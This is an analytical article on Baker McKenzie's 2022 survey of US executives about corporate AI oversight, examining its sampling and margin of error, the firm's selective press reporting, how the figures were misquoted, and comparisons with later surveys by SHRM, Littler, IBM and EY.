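# Baker McKenzie's 2022 "Risky Business" survey of corporate AI oversight

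## Who ran the survey, whom it asked and how

Baker McKenzie's *Risky Business* (2022) is a survey of 500 US executives on how their companies use and supervise artificial intelligence (AI). Its headline result is that only 4% called AI's risks to their companies "significant." Baker McKenzie, a global law firm with about 13,000 people, commissioned Coleman Parkes Research to question the executives in December 2021 and January 2022, and published the answers as slides on March 30, 2022.

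### Why a law firm was asking about AI

The survey deals with a company's C-suite and its board of directors. The C-suite consists of the most senior managers, who run the business and whose titles begin with "chief", such as chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer. In the traditional pattern described in the legal text *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, shareholders choose the board, and the board appoints the chief executive and oversees the officers' work. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. A board can also delegate almost all of its authority to committees of its members, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, so a few directors may oversee AI instead of the whole board.

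Coleman Parkes surveyed only executives. The survey's findings about boards are therefore managers' beliefs about the people who supervise them, although some chief executives also sit on the board. The survey is about AI oversight, meaning the people, committees and rules that a company puts in place to check how it uses AI. One example is a chief AI officer (CAIO), a senior executive responsible for AI across the company.

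Baker McKenzie's slides came out eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when much of the AI that companies used was predictive software that scored, sorted or forecast. The California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024) recounts an April 2021 hearing at which experts told the state's civil rights regulator that employers commonly used such tools at every stage of hiring, from recruitment to the analysis of interviews. Some employers had chatbots that scheduled interviews and asked screening questions, according to *EEOC Prepares to Tackle Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias*, a note by the law firm Proskauer. Baker McKenzie's slides class these products, along with software that tracks attendance, productivity and performance, as AI-enabled HR tools.

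The legal worry was algorithmic bias, in which a system's outputs systematically disadvantage some group of people, whether or not anyone intends it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California FEHC Proposes Sweeping Regulations Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives two examples. A test that measures reaction time may screen out applicants with certain disabilities, and software that analyzes facial expressions in a video interview may screen out applicants of a particular race or national origin.

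US discrimination law already covered such cases, and regulators had started to say so. On October 28, 2021, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces that law in the workplace, launched an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness. The EEOC (2021) promised listening sessions and guidance, and said it had been examining AI and big data in hiring since at least 2016.

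New York City went further with *Local Law 144* (2021), which forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city council passed the law on November 10, 2021, and the mayor neither signed nor vetoed it. AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, dates its enactment to December 11, in the first of the survey's two months. The law was the first in the US to require audits of this kind, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City's Groundbreaking New Law Will Require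 Audits of AI* (2021). Illinois and Maryland already regulated hiring technology, according to Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Regulates Workplace Artificial Intelligence Recruitment and Selection Tools* (2021).

California's draft rules followed on March 15, 2022. They would have banned tools that tend to screen out people based on a protected characteristic, unless the employer could show that the test was job-related and a business necessity. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the rules would also have covered the vendors who sell the tools.

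The timing matters for interpreting the answers. The executives responded before California had published anything and a year before New York's law took effect. They could have known that ordinary discrimination law applied to their software, but most rules written specifically for it did not yet exist.

### Whom Coleman Parkes questioned

The 500 respondents were US-based C-level executives who said they were part of the team that decides how their company adopts, uses and manages AI. Coleman Parkes reached them by telephone and email.

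The survey cannot show how common AI is among US companies in general, because a company with no AI, or with nobody in charge of it, could hardly supply a respondent. The respondents knew the subject better than a random executive would, but they had also helped to make the arrangements they were rating, which gave them more reason to think well of how their company handled AI.

Two later descriptions of the sample are wrong. The first is that it covered North America, when no respondent was in Canada or Mexico. The address of Baker McKenzie's web page on the survey contains the words "north-america-ai-survey," and the World Economic Forum's *How can organizations prepare for generative AI?* (2023) calls it the firm's "2022 North America AI survey." The label probably comes from the team behind the survey, the firm's North America AI and machine learning practice, one of whose listed contacts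 works in Toronto.

The second error is to treat the companies' average revenue as a minimum. The slides describe companies "with at least $10.3 billion in annual revenues on average," but such a sample could include much smaller companies. Nine companies with revenues of $1 billion and one with $94 billion also average $10.3 billion. Vanian (2022), in *Most executives are clueless when it comes to this aspect*, a *Fortune* newsletter, wrote of companies with "at least $10 billion in annual sales," and EMARKETER's *Biggest AI-Related Risks US Executives Are Currently Facing, Jan 2022* (2022) dropped the words "on average." The firm's wording makes the mistake easy because it combines "at least" with "on average." Perhaps respondents picked revenue brackets and someone averaged the lower ends, but that is a guess. Nobody outside the project can tell how much revenue the smallest company had.

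One sentence would have prevented this. KPMG's *Methodology and acknowledgments* (2022), for a survey of chief executives in the same year, gives a true minimum of $500 million in company revenue. It also reports that 36% of the 400 US respondents led companies with at least $10 billion in revenue, and it names the 11 industries they came from.

### The margin of error

The slides state a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points. A margin of error is the range within which a random sample's result is likely to lie from the true figure, through chance alone. The usual formula, at the customary 95% level of confidence, is

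margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / N)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and N, the base, is the number who were asked. The result is largest when p is 50%, and pollsters usually quote that figure. For 500 people it comes to 4.4 points, which Baker McKenzie evidently rounded down. A margin of exactly 4 would take 600 people.

Several questions went to fewer than 500, and for those the margin is wider:

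| People asked (N) | Subject of the question | Margin at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Most questions, including the one on risk | 4.4 points |
| 384 | How well the company's documented policies work | 5.0 points |
| 377 | Who checks and oversees AI-enabled HR tools | 5.0 points |
| 319 | Who oversees AI where there is no CAIO | 5.5 points |
| 270 | Whether the company has processes for risks from AI vendors | 6.0 points |

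The first four bases are easy to explain. For instance, 377 is the number of respondents whose companies used AI in HR. But the slides don't explain why only 270 people answered the question on vendors.

The stated margin of four points is too wide for the headline figure of 4%, because the margin shrinks as a percentage moves away from 50%. Four percent of 500 is 20 people, or between 18 and 22 allowing for rounding. The formula gives a margin of 1.7 points for 20 out of 500, though a symmetrical range is slightly inaccurate this close to zero. The Wilson interval, a standard correction for small percentages, runs from roughly 2.6% to 6.1%. Chance alone therefore makes little difference to the headline finding, since even at the top of that range about one executive in sixteen chose "significant."

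This arithmetic assumes a random sample, in which every member of the population had a known chance of selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, states in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin of sampling error "does not apply to opt-in online surveys and other non-probability based polls." In an earlier report, quoted by Langer (2026), AAPOR called it "misleading" to report a margin for an opt-in or self-identified sample.

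AAPOR's formal rule is slightly less strict than that. Since 2015, it has let researchers publish a measure of precision for a non-random sample if they also describe the statistical model behind it and how they checked the model's assumptions. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2020), in force when Baker McKenzie published, included that condition. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) keeps it and adds that researchers who give no such measure must state that the sample was non-random and how this may affect the conclusions. The code binds AAPOR's members, but AAPOR says it expects the same of all survey researchers.

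The sample was probably not random. Baker McKenzie describes no random selection and no list from which Coleman Parkes drew names, and there is no public register of AI decision-makers to draw from. The term "self-identified" doesn't rule out a random sample, because it refers to the executives' role in AI decisions, and a researcher could draw companies at random and then ask each executive about that role. The reported margin of "+/- 4%" is probably the standard formula applied to a non-random sample. Without a statistical model to support it, the margin reflects little more than the number of people who answered.

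Even for surveys that start with a random sample, the textbook margin of error tends to be too small. AAPOR (2016) lists refusals and weighting among the reasons, and asks researchers to disclose any clustering, such as several respondents from one household or, in this case, several executives from one company. If the 500 respondents came in pairs from 250 companies, two well-informed colleagues would give the same answer to a factual question, such as whether their company has a CAIO. The survey would then have only 250 independent observations on that question, and the margin would be 6.2 points. The slides refer to "75% of companies" and "64% of companies" as though each respondent came from a different company, but the firm does not disclose whether that was so.

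### What the slides leave out

The slides cover the basics of the 2020 code reasonably well and disclose more than many commercial surveys do. They name the sponsor and the research company, state the months of the interviews and how people were contacted, and print each question's wording and the number of people who answered it.

The slides do not say how the researchers recruited the 500 respondents, whether they set quotas, what they paid people to take part, how they weighted the answers or how they checked their quality. AAPOR asks researchers to disclose all of this immediately. The slides also omit the response rate, which AAPOR's code requires researchers to supply on request. They do not break the sample down by job title, so readers cannot tell whether most respondents were chief technology officers or chief legal officers, who might see AI's risks differently. They describe the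 respondents' industries only as "a range of industries," and they do not include any definition of AI that respondents may have been given.

Another law firm's survey, conducted in February and March 2022, shows that fuller disclosure was feasible. CMS's *Methodology* (2022) reports that the researchers screened 510 risk managers and in-house lawyers by telephone before sending them a web form, and it breaks the respondents down by industry, job title and country.

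Recruitment matters more than usual here because top executives are hard to reach. Researchscape's *Conducting C-Suite Surveys in 2021* (2021) reports that C-suite interviews are very hard to get at companies with revenues above $20 million, and describes suppliers who offered such interviews without verifying anyone's title. Researchscape sells surveys itself and was criticizing competitors, so its report is weak evidence about the trade and no evidence about Coleman Parkes. Still, the difficulty it describes is a reason to want to know how the survey got answers from 500 executives, at companies averaging $10.3 billion in revenue, within two months.

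### The firm's interest

Baker McKenzie was selling advice on the problem its survey describes. The firm ends its press release on the results by saying that it develops AI governance and oversight programs and is "helping to lead the way in formulating the job functions of a CAIO." The last slide has a notice that the document may qualify as "Attorney Advertising," a label some jurisdictions require on lawyers' promotional material. In June 2022 the firm reused the figures in a leaflet, *AI and Corporate Oversight in the United States* (2022), which advises businesses to consult practitioners who understand regulators and lists three partners to contact. One of them, Bradford Newman, who leads the AI practice, had been urging companies to put AI expertise in the C-suite since 2015, according to VentureBeat's *This AI attorney says companies need a chief AI officer pronto*.

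An interest of this kind is common in business surveys, and it is no reason to think anyone invented or altered the answers. An outside company did the interviewing. The slides include results that don't help a sales pitch, such as the 97% who had documented processes for handling risks from AI vendors. Newman also told VentureBeat that the survey's figure for companies with a CAIO, just over a third, was "generous," and someone who had falsified the results would be unlikely to question them.

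The interest could more easily influence the choice of questions and the later selection of results. The June leaflet lists eight "proof points" from the survey, all of them shortcomings, and omits the 97% figure.

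## What the executives answered and how the firm reported it

The headline figure comes from a single question. Coleman Parkes asked all 500 executives how far they believed there was "potential enterprise risk associated with the use of AI technology." An enterprise risk is a risk to the company as a whole, not to one project or department. Baker McKenzie's slides show these answers:

| Answer | Share of the 500 | Approximate number of people |
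|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| Minimal | 26% | 130 |
| Moderate | 19% | 95 |
| Somewhat significant | 52% | 260 |
| Significant | 4% | 20 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

Only 4% of the executives called the risk "significant," the highest answer on the scale. But 56% chose either that or the next answer down, "somewhat significant," which ranked above "moderate."

The wording of the scale makes the 4% hard to interpret. "Somewhat significant" ranks above "moderate" on the slide, but the two mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, and someone who heard the options over the telephone may not have noticed which was higher. The scale also stops at "significant," whereas the survey's question about how well companies' AI policies worked offered "extremely effective" above "effective." If the risk question had offered "extremely significant," some of the 52% might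 well have chosen "significant," though it is impossible to know how many.

Baker McKenzie's press release opens with the finding that 100% of executives saw some risk and only 4% called it significant. It leaves out the 52% who chose the second-highest answer, a figure the slides give directly below the 4%.

### The risks they named

Coleman Parkes also asked all 500 to name the biggest current AI-related risks to their organizations, and accepted more than one answer:

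| Risk | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 69% |
| Data privacy | 65% |
| Legal liability | 57% |
| Compliance with various state and local regulations | 57% |
| Lack of understanding of the technology | 49% |
| Reliance on outside suppliers of algorithms | 47% |
| Lack of regulation with clear guidelines | 47% |
| Organizational reputation | 46% |
| Recruitment fairness and algorithm bias | 39% |
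| Physical safety | 24% |

These shares add up to 500%, so the average executive named five of the ten risks. The shares measure how many executives named each risk, not how serious they thought it was.

The answer's wording partly explains the low figure for bias, because it tied bias to recruitment. About a quarter of the executives worked at companies that used no AI in HR, so they had little reason to choose that answer. Among the 377 whose companies did use AI in HR, at most 52% named bias, which would be the share if all 195 people who chose the answer were in this group. The slides do not give the actual share.

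### Who oversees the tools

Of the 500 executives surveyed, 75% said their organizations used AI for HR. The question covered "anything related to HR or employment," from identifying candidates to analyzing attendance. A company that used AI only for attendance would count, so the share that used it in hiring could be well below 75%.

Two questions asked which departments were responsible for oversight, one about HR tools and the other about AI across the company. Respondents could name several departments:

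| Department | AI-enabled HR tools (N = 377) | AI across the company (N = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and IT | 75% | 83% |
| Information security | 67% | 70% |
| Human resources | 54% | 48% |
| Risk management | 42% | 45% |
| Operations | 37% | 40% |
| Legal | 27% | 27% |

Respondents named three departments on average in each case, so companies usually split the job among departments. Technology departments ranked first on both lists and legal departments ranked last.

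The remaining questions dealt with particular safeguards, senior posts and the board:

| Subject | N | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone evaluates HR tools for bias before the company buys and installs them | 377 | Yes 95%, no 5% |
| Someone is responsible for how algorithms rank data up or down, in order to identify bias | 500 | Yes 61%, no 39% |
| Someone reviews AI outcomes and can override them | 500 | For all tools 47%, for some tools 50%, no 3% |
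| Documented processes for AI risks from vendors | 270 | Yes 97%, no 3% |
| Documented testing policies for AI risks, including bias | 500 | Documented 76%, undocumented 23%, no policies 1% |
| Effectiveness of the documented policies | 384 | Extremely effective 22%, effective 54%, somewhat effective 24%, not effective 0% |
| A dedicated CAIO | 500 | Yes 36%, planned within two years 43%, planned later 15%, no plans 6% |
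| Board arrangements for AI (several answers possible) | 500 | Committee 77%, documented division of responsibility 64%, regular reports from managers 58%, members with AI expertise 41%, none of these 3% |
| The board's awareness | 500 | Fully aware 62%, not fully aware 38%, no 1% |
| Past AI-related litigation, inquiry or enforcement | 500 | Inquiry only 17%, neither inquiry nor enforcement 83% |

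The awareness question asked whether the board was "being made aware of the potential enterprise risk" of AI, but the two main answers were that the board was or was not fully aware of how the organization *uses* AI. A board might know every AI product the company has bought and never have discussed what could go wrong with them. An executive at that company could truthfully have chosen "fully aware," so the 62% figure does not measure how many boards understood the risks.

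If 77% of companies had a board committee overseeing AI and senior managers reported regularly to the board at 58%, then at least 19% had the committee without the regular reports. It is unclear what those committees relied on to do their work.

The question about past trouble mentioned litigation, but neither answer on the slide does. The slide lists 17%, about 85 executives, as "inquiry only," which implies that they had faced no lawsuit. It lists the other 83% as having faced "neither inquiry nor enforcement actions," which strictly does not rule out lawsuits.

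### What the firm made of the answers

Bradford Newman, the head of Baker McKenzie's AI practice, was one of three partners who interpreted the results for the press. He argued that executives were underestimating a legal danger that was about to grow. He saw "an extraordinary amount of potential downside risk" in using algorithms to manage people, and predicted both government enforcement and civil lawsuits. He told VentureBeat that companies had "a false sense of security." No single law covered AI, he said, so a well-meaning employee could not point senior managers to a rule they had to follow. He said the danger was still theoretical, and that senior executives do not usually respond to theoretical dangers.

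Cybersecurity ranked so far above bias, Newman told Vanian, because technologists led many corporate AI projects and cared mainly about whether the AI worked and was secure from hackers. Bias was "way down there," he said, because in most companies "legal and HR come in last."

In the press release, George Avraam, who chairs the firm's North American employment practice, said he was not surprised that chief technologists played a large part in oversight, but the "lack of involvement" of legal and HR departments concerned him. He argued that senior HR executives understand how bias can harm a workforce and should have a bigger role in developing and overseeing AI tools.

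Pamela Church, who chairs the intellectual property and technology practice, argued for a CAIO with oversight across all departments, so that someone had a complete view of the risks. Newman told VentureBeat that the CAIO would report to the chief executive, rank alongside the chief financial officer, and have some background in computer science, ethics and law. Baker McKenzie's September 2022 web page, *North America AI Survey*, groups the partners' comments under three needs: risk mitigation, CAIOs, and HR and legal oversight.

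The slides support some of this. Technology departments clearly had the largest role. Among the 500 executives, 57% named legal liability as one of the biggest AI risks, but only 27% said the legal department was responsible for overseeing AI across the company. Even if those two groups overlapped as much as possible, at least 30% of respondents named legal liability as a major risk but did not say the legal department oversaw AI. The press release does not compare the two figures, though the comparison is better evidence for Avraam's argument than anything the release includes.

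But Avraam was talking about which departments were involved, when the question was about which were responsible. The release also reports that 54% of organizations involve HR and that 27% consult legal. A legal department that reviewed every AI contract but left the oversight to IT would have been involved without being responsible. The survey also had no question about when each department joined a project, so it cannot show that lawyers and HR staff came in too late. The summary at the front of the slides goes further and assigns the oversight of HR tools to the technology department, "not HR," although more than half of the companies with such tools gave HR a share of the responsibility.

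The charge of overconfidence is harder to support from the survey. Showing that executives underestimate a risk requires comparing their estimate with the actual risk, or at least with an independent estimate of it. The survey collected only the executives' estimates. For the comparison, Baker McKenzie relied on its partners' professional judgment about where the law was heading. That judgment may have been sound, and a lawyer who follows regulators closely may know more about the subject than a chief technology officer, but it was not a finding of the survey. The same objection applies to VentureBeat's report, based on its interview with Newman, that executives "inflated" the risk of cyber intrusions.

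The firm also suggested that executives were complacent because so few of their companies had been in trouble. If that were right, the 85 or so executives whose companies had faced an inquiry should have rated the risks higher than the other 415 did. The firm could have checked this, but the slides do not compare the two groups' ratings.

The release is also selective about safeguards. It reports that 24% of companies had undocumented policies or none, without mentioning that only 1% had none. It also omits that 95% had someone to evaluate HR tools for bias before purchase and that 97% had processes for vendor risks. Executives were describing their own companies, which might lead a skeptical reader to discount both these figures and the less flattering ones that the release includes.

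### Where the firm's text departs from its slides

The most misleading statement in the release is that the 64% of companies without a chief AI officer (CAIO) were "in no rush to hire or appoint one." The release adds that 58% would probably hire one at some point, but that figure combines two answers that the slides report separately. Of all the companies surveyed, 43% planned to hire a CAIO within two years and 15% planned to do so later. Another 6% had no CAIO and no plans to hire one. Two thirds of the companies without a CAIO therefore expected to have one by about the start of 2024. If they had all followed through, 79% of the companies in the survey would have had one.

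The release also wrongly gives 42% as the share of organizations that consult operations about HR tools. The correct figure is 37%, and 42% is the share that consult risk management. The release attributes the 54% for HR to "survey respondents" in general, although only the 377 executives at companies with AI in HR answered that question.

The summary at the front of the slides also misstates the result on vendors, reporting that 97% have policies for AI risks "from all vendors." The firm asked only 270 of the 500 executives about this, and the question was about documented processes for risks created by vendors, without the word "all." About 262 of them said yes, or 52% of the full sample. The share among all 500 could be much higher, but it is unknown how the other 230 would have answered.

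The summary also reports that all the executives said their boards had some awareness of AI's risks, although 1% had answered "no." It describes the 61% as having "a team in place to uprank/downrank data," which makes it sound as if employees were doing the ranking themselves. The executives were asked whether anyone was responsible for managing how algorithms do this, as when an algorithm moves job applicants up or down a list.

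### How the figures traveled

Other publications repeated some of these errors. In *As AI usage proliferates, new study finds companies may be underestimating business*, written for a public relations trade publication, Carufel (2022) repeated most of the press release almost word for word. He improved the release's "half (54%)" to "more than half," but kept the wrong figure for operations and the phrase "in no rush." VentureBeat repeated that 61% had a team to rank data up or down, and that every executive credited the board with some awareness of the risks.

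Other writers added their own exaggerations. Today's General Counsel's *Why Companies Underestimate the Risk Of AI* (2022), a short item for company lawyers, said that technology and security departments "almost always" handle the adoption of AI. The survey asked about oversight rather than adoption, and a quarter of the companies with AI-enabled HR tools did not name the technology department. Vanian reported nearly the whole risk scale, including the "just over half" who answered "somewhat significant," but he began by writing that most executives "seem oblivious" to AI's legal and reputational risks. In the same survey, 57% named legal liability among their biggest risks and 46% named reputation.

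The worst errors are in AI Business' *Study Reveals C-Suite May Be Underestimating AI Threats*. The article reverses the result on chief AI officers, reporting that about 36% of respondents did *not* have one. It also states that more than half "cannot override outcomes resulting from the use of AI." In fact, 53% could not override all of their AI tools, but only 3% had nobody who could override any of them.

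The second mistake probably started with Baker McKenzie's own leaflet on the survey, which states that less than half of respondents "can override some AI-enabled outcomes with all their AI tools." This sentence garbles the results by combining the answers for "some" and "all." Anyone who took it to mean that less than half could override some outcomes would conclude that more than half could override none. AI Business evidently worked from the leaflet, since its closing recommendations follow the leaflet's advice point by point.

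The firm's lawyers also overstated what the results showed. Newman (2022), in *Invitation A Conversation with Special Guest Speaker EEOC Commissioner Keith Sonderling*, used the survey to promote an October client event and described it as a study of "AI-enabled hiring and promotion tools." Several questions were about such tools, but the 4% came from a question about AI in general. Coleman Parkes never asked whether hiring software posed a significant risk, but a client who read the invitation and then saw the headline figure could easily have concluded that only 4% of executives thought it did.

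Writing for the firm in May 2023, Katzenstein, Newman and colleagues (2023) repeated the 4% figure in a World Economic Forum article about generative AI. They cited it as a sign that business leaders "may currently underappreciate" AI's risks, and wrote that "currently" only 54% of organizations involved HR in decisions about AI tools. They gave the survey's year as 2022 but did not mention that the interviews had ended in January of that year, ten months before ChatGPT's release.

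The answers were at least 15 months old when the article appeared, and they described executives' views of an earlier generation of software. The authors also warned that employees might put trade secrets into chatbots, and that it was uncertain who owned what people enter into such systems and what comes out. The ten risks in the survey did not include trade secrets or copyright.

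## How other surveys compare

Professional bodies, consultancies and other law firms have surveyed companies on many of the same subjects. Their results provide a check on Baker McKenzie's findings about how many companies used AI in HR, how many had a chief AI officer (CAIO), and how much AI's risks worried executives.

### AI in HR

The survey closest in time is by the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional body with more than 300,000 members. SHRM questioned a random sample of its active members between February 1 and 17, 2022, within weeks of Coleman Parkes's last interviews, and 1,688 took part. Nearly one in four reported that their organization used automation or AI for HR, compared with 75% in Baker McKenzie's survey.

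Company size explains part of the gap. SHRM found such tools at 16% of organizations with fewer than 100 workers and at 42% of those with 5,000 or more. Companies averaging $10.3 billion in revenue mostly belong in the larger group, so 42% is the fairer figure to compare with Baker McKenzie's 75%.

Baker McKenzie's survey effectively excluded companies without AI, which could account for the rest of the difference. Suppose 42% of large companies used AI in HR and 56% used AI for anything at all. Among companies with AI, the share using it in HR would then be 42 ÷ 56, or 75%. The 56% is hypothetical, but the example shows that both surveys could be right.

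The wording probably affected the results too, though it is hard to tell in which direction. Baker McKenzie listed many examples, including the analysis of attendance and productivity, which may have reminded executives of software they would not have thought of as HR tools. But SHRM counted automation as well as AI. It found that members used the technology mostly for recruitment and hiring, and its article on the results describes it as "more accurately intelligent automation."

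Survey results also depend on who answers, and the best evidence of this is in Littler's *2024 AI C-Suite Survey Report* (2024). Littler, a law firm that represents employers, surveyed 336 US executives online in June and July 2024, all of whom said they were familiar with their organization's use of AI. It asked how AI was assisting with HR and recruitment, whether across the company or through use by individual employees. Among top legal officers, 52% said their company did not use AI for this at all, compared with 31% of chief executives and 18% of HR chiefs.

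Niloy Ray, a Littler lawyer, considered the HR chiefs' answers more reliable because HR chiefs are closer to the work. Law360's *Do GCs Even Know Company's AI Use?*, which quotes him, goes further and suggests that 82% of HR departments were using AI while about half of their legal chiefs didn't know it. That doesn't follow from the figures, because Littler did not report matching HR and legal chiefs from the same company. The HR chiefs may have worked at companies that used more AI.

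If Ray is right, the gap between the SHRM and Baker McKenzie figures becomes harder to explain. SHRM surveyed HR professionals, who should have known about AI in HR, and still got the lower figure. Baker McKenzie did not disclose how many of its respondents were HR chiefs.

Littler (2026) has since questioned 303 lawyers, HR professionals and executives, of whom 54% reported AI in HR. The four results look odd side by side:

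| Survey | When | Who answered | Share using AI in HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker McKenzie | December 2021–January 2022 | 500 US executives who helped manage AI | 75% |
| SHRM | February 2022 | 1,688 HR professionals | About 25% |
| Littler | June–July 2024 | 336 US executives | 66% |
| Littler | March 2026 | 303 US lawyers, HR professionals and executives | 54% |

The drop in Littler's figure for AI use in HR between 2024 and 2026 is not good evidence that companies were giving it up, because both the mix of respondents and the question changed. Lawyers made up 37% of respondents in 2024 and 62% in 2026. If the lawyers and HR professionals of 2026 had answered as the legal and HR chiefs did in 2024, the change in respondents alone would have lowered the result from 66% to about 60%. The 2024 question listed eight uses of AI within HR, including drafting job descriptions, while the 2026 question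 listed HR as a single item among business areas.

Among Baker McKenzie's respondents with AI in HR, 95% had someone to evaluate the tools for bias before purchase, but SHRM's survey suggests that some of these evaluators may have had little information to work with. SHRM found that 92% of users bought at least some of their tools from vendors, and that only two in five of those buyers called their vendor "very transparent" about protecting against bias.

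### Chief AI officers

The two-year hiring plans that executives described to Baker McKenzie would have raised the share of companies with a CAIO from 36% to 79% by early 2024. IBM, which has published the best-known later figures, put the share at 11% for 2023. Its *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026) reports that 76% of organizations had a CAIO in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier.

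In date order, these figures would mean that more than two thirds of CAIOs disappeared between 2022 and 2023, and that half of all organizations then created the post in a single year. The sources of the figures explain why they do not form a trend:

| Year | Share with a CAIO | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36% | Baker McKenzie's 500 US executives who helped manage AI |
| 2023 | 11% | A magazine article that IBM cites |
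| 2025 | 26% | More than 2,300 organizations that IBM contacted for a survey of CAIOs |
| 2026 | 76% | IBM's survey of 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders worldwide |

A note in IBM Institute for Business Value's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025) credits the 11% to a November 2023 *CIO* magazine article by David Weldon, not to an IBM survey. The web page for the same study, *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*, gives the figure without the credit, so a reader could easily take it for an earlier round of IBM's research.

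The 26% seems to be a by-product of recruitment. IBM and its partners wanted to survey chief AI officers (CAIOs) in 22 countries and ended up with 624 respondents, which is 26% of 2,400. The percentage is therefore probably the share of contacted organizations that could provide someone to interview. IBM chose the sample to cover different regions and parts of companies, not at random. The 2026 figure comes from chief executives, whom IBM asked about their companies in general. Some of the increase is probably real, but the surveys cannot show how much.

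Surveys also use the title of chief AI officer (CAIO) loosely. IBM Institute for Business Value counted "equivalents" of a CAIO, and included people responsible for AI in only one business unit or region. Baker McKenzie asked about a "dedicated" CAIO, which sounds stricter, but VentureBeat described the firm's respondents as having "something like" one. Newman called even the reported share "generous." He thought most boards relied on a mix of chief information officers, security chiefs and heads of HR, none of whom had the authority he had in mind for the role.

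Newman wanted a chief AI officer (CAIO) who reported to the chief executive. In IBM's 2025 survey, 57% of CAIOs reported to the chief executive or the board. Applying that share to the 26% of organizations with a CAIO gives about 15% with one at roughly the level he described.

Even those 15% might not have satisfied Newman, who saw the CAIO mainly as a supervisor in charge of monitoring and compliance. The CAIOs IBM surveyed said companies had created their jobs mainly to set AI strategy and speed up adoption, and IBM acknowledged that ethics and governance might not be their direct responsibility. A company can therefore appoint a CAIO without improving its AI oversight.

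Nobody has reported whether the companies that told Baker McKenzie they would hire a CAIO went on to do so. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) gives reason for some skepticism about executives' AI forecasts. In 2024 nearly half of chief executives expected that advanced AI would mainly be driving growth by 2026, but in 2026 only 10% said it was. Part of that drop may be because IBM changed its definition of "advanced AI" from generative AI to agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence.

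### Concern about risk

Littler's 2024 report found nearly 85% of executives concerned about lawsuits over AI in HR, compared with Baker McKenzie's 4%, but the two figures were counted differently. Littler's includes everyone who expressed any concern, whether to a large (20%), moderate (34%) or small (30%) extent. Baker McKenzie's figure includes only those who chose the top answer. Counted that way, Littler's figure would have been 20%. Baker McKenzie's would have been 100% if it had included every level of concern.

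The top two answers add up to 54% in Littler's survey and 56% in Baker McKenzie's. The questions and scales differ, so the close match is partly luck. Still, Littler presented its results as evidence that executives were worried, while Baker McKenzie presented fairly similar results as evidence that they were not worried enough.

The 2026 Littler survey shows the effect of wording even more clearly, because the same 303 people answered both questions. When Littler asked which kinds of AI-related litigation concerned their organization, 79% chose at least one. When it asked about *employment-related* litigation and listed AI as one of 13 areas, 32% chose AI. The second figure was up from 16% in 2025, so concern probably did grow, but a writer could accurately report either 79% or 32% from the same survey.

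Littler also asked about safeguards, and its respondents reported fewer of them than Baker McKenzie's had four years earlier:

| Safeguard | Baker McKenzie, early 2022 | Littler, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 76% (testing for AI risks) | 68% (use of AI at work) |
| Committee | 77% (of the board) | 45% (any committee responsible for AI oversight) |
| Checks on AI vendors | 97% (of the 270 asked) | 45% |

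Company size doesn't explain all of this, since only 54% of the large employers in Littler's survey had an oversight committee. The respondents' jobs may explain more. Baker McKenzie's executives described arrangements they had helped make, whereas most of Littler's respondents were lawyers, who may not know about every control. In Littler's 2024 survey, among companies with a policy on generative AI, 56% of chief executives and HR chiefs reported audits and reviews of its use, compared with 27% of top legal officers. Companies in 2022 may also have had more procedures on paper than in practice, and later respondents may have applied a higher standard.

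EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) is the survey most like Baker McKenzie's in its choice of respondents. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 975 executives in 21 countries in March and April 2025. All had some responsibility for AI and worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Baker McKenzie did not give a minimum revenue for its respondents' organizations.

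EY found that chief executives were more worried than their colleagues. On average, 38% of them were concerned about the principles of responsible AI, compared with 23% to 28% of people in other senior roles. They were also less confident in their safeguards, and only 18% said their organization had strong controls for fairness and bias, compared with 33% across the C-suite. A sample with many chief executives would look more cautious than one with many chief technology officers, so Baker McKenzie's 4% is hard to interpret because the firm did not report respondents' job titles.

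Like Baker McKenzie, EY concluded that executives were not worried enough. It based this on a separate survey of consumers, who were about twice as worried. This at least provides a second group for comparison, but neither consumers' fears nor a law partner's judgment measures the actual risk.

### Baker McKenzie's later surveys

Baker McKenzie does not appear to have asked its 2022 questions again. The "North America AI Survey" it put online in September 2022 is the same survey under another name. The firm's newer figures on AI come mostly from its annual disputes forecast, for which it questions 600 senior lawyers and others responsible for litigation. They work in the US, the UK, Germany, Singapore, Hong Kong and Brazil, at organizations with revenue above $500 million.

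In the 2025 edition, Baker McKenzie reports that 44% of respondents ranked AI among their top three dispute risks, just behind cybersecurity and data privacy at 45%. The newest edition (Baker McKenzie, 2026) reports 6% for AI, but that figure counts only respondents who ranked it first. This change of measure accounts for most of the apparent drop.

Baker McKenzie's *Global Disputes Forecast 2026* (2026) compares the two years on the top-three measure, but only for five kinds of dispute, which do not include AI. The figure for AI can be roughly estimated from employment disputes, which 8% of respondents ranked first and 25% placed in their top three. If AI followed the same pattern, about 19% would have placed it in their top three. Concern about AI relative to other disputes may therefore have fallen by more than half. Yet in the same survey 80% were concerned about "technology and data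 risk," a category that combined AI with cybersecurity and data privacy.

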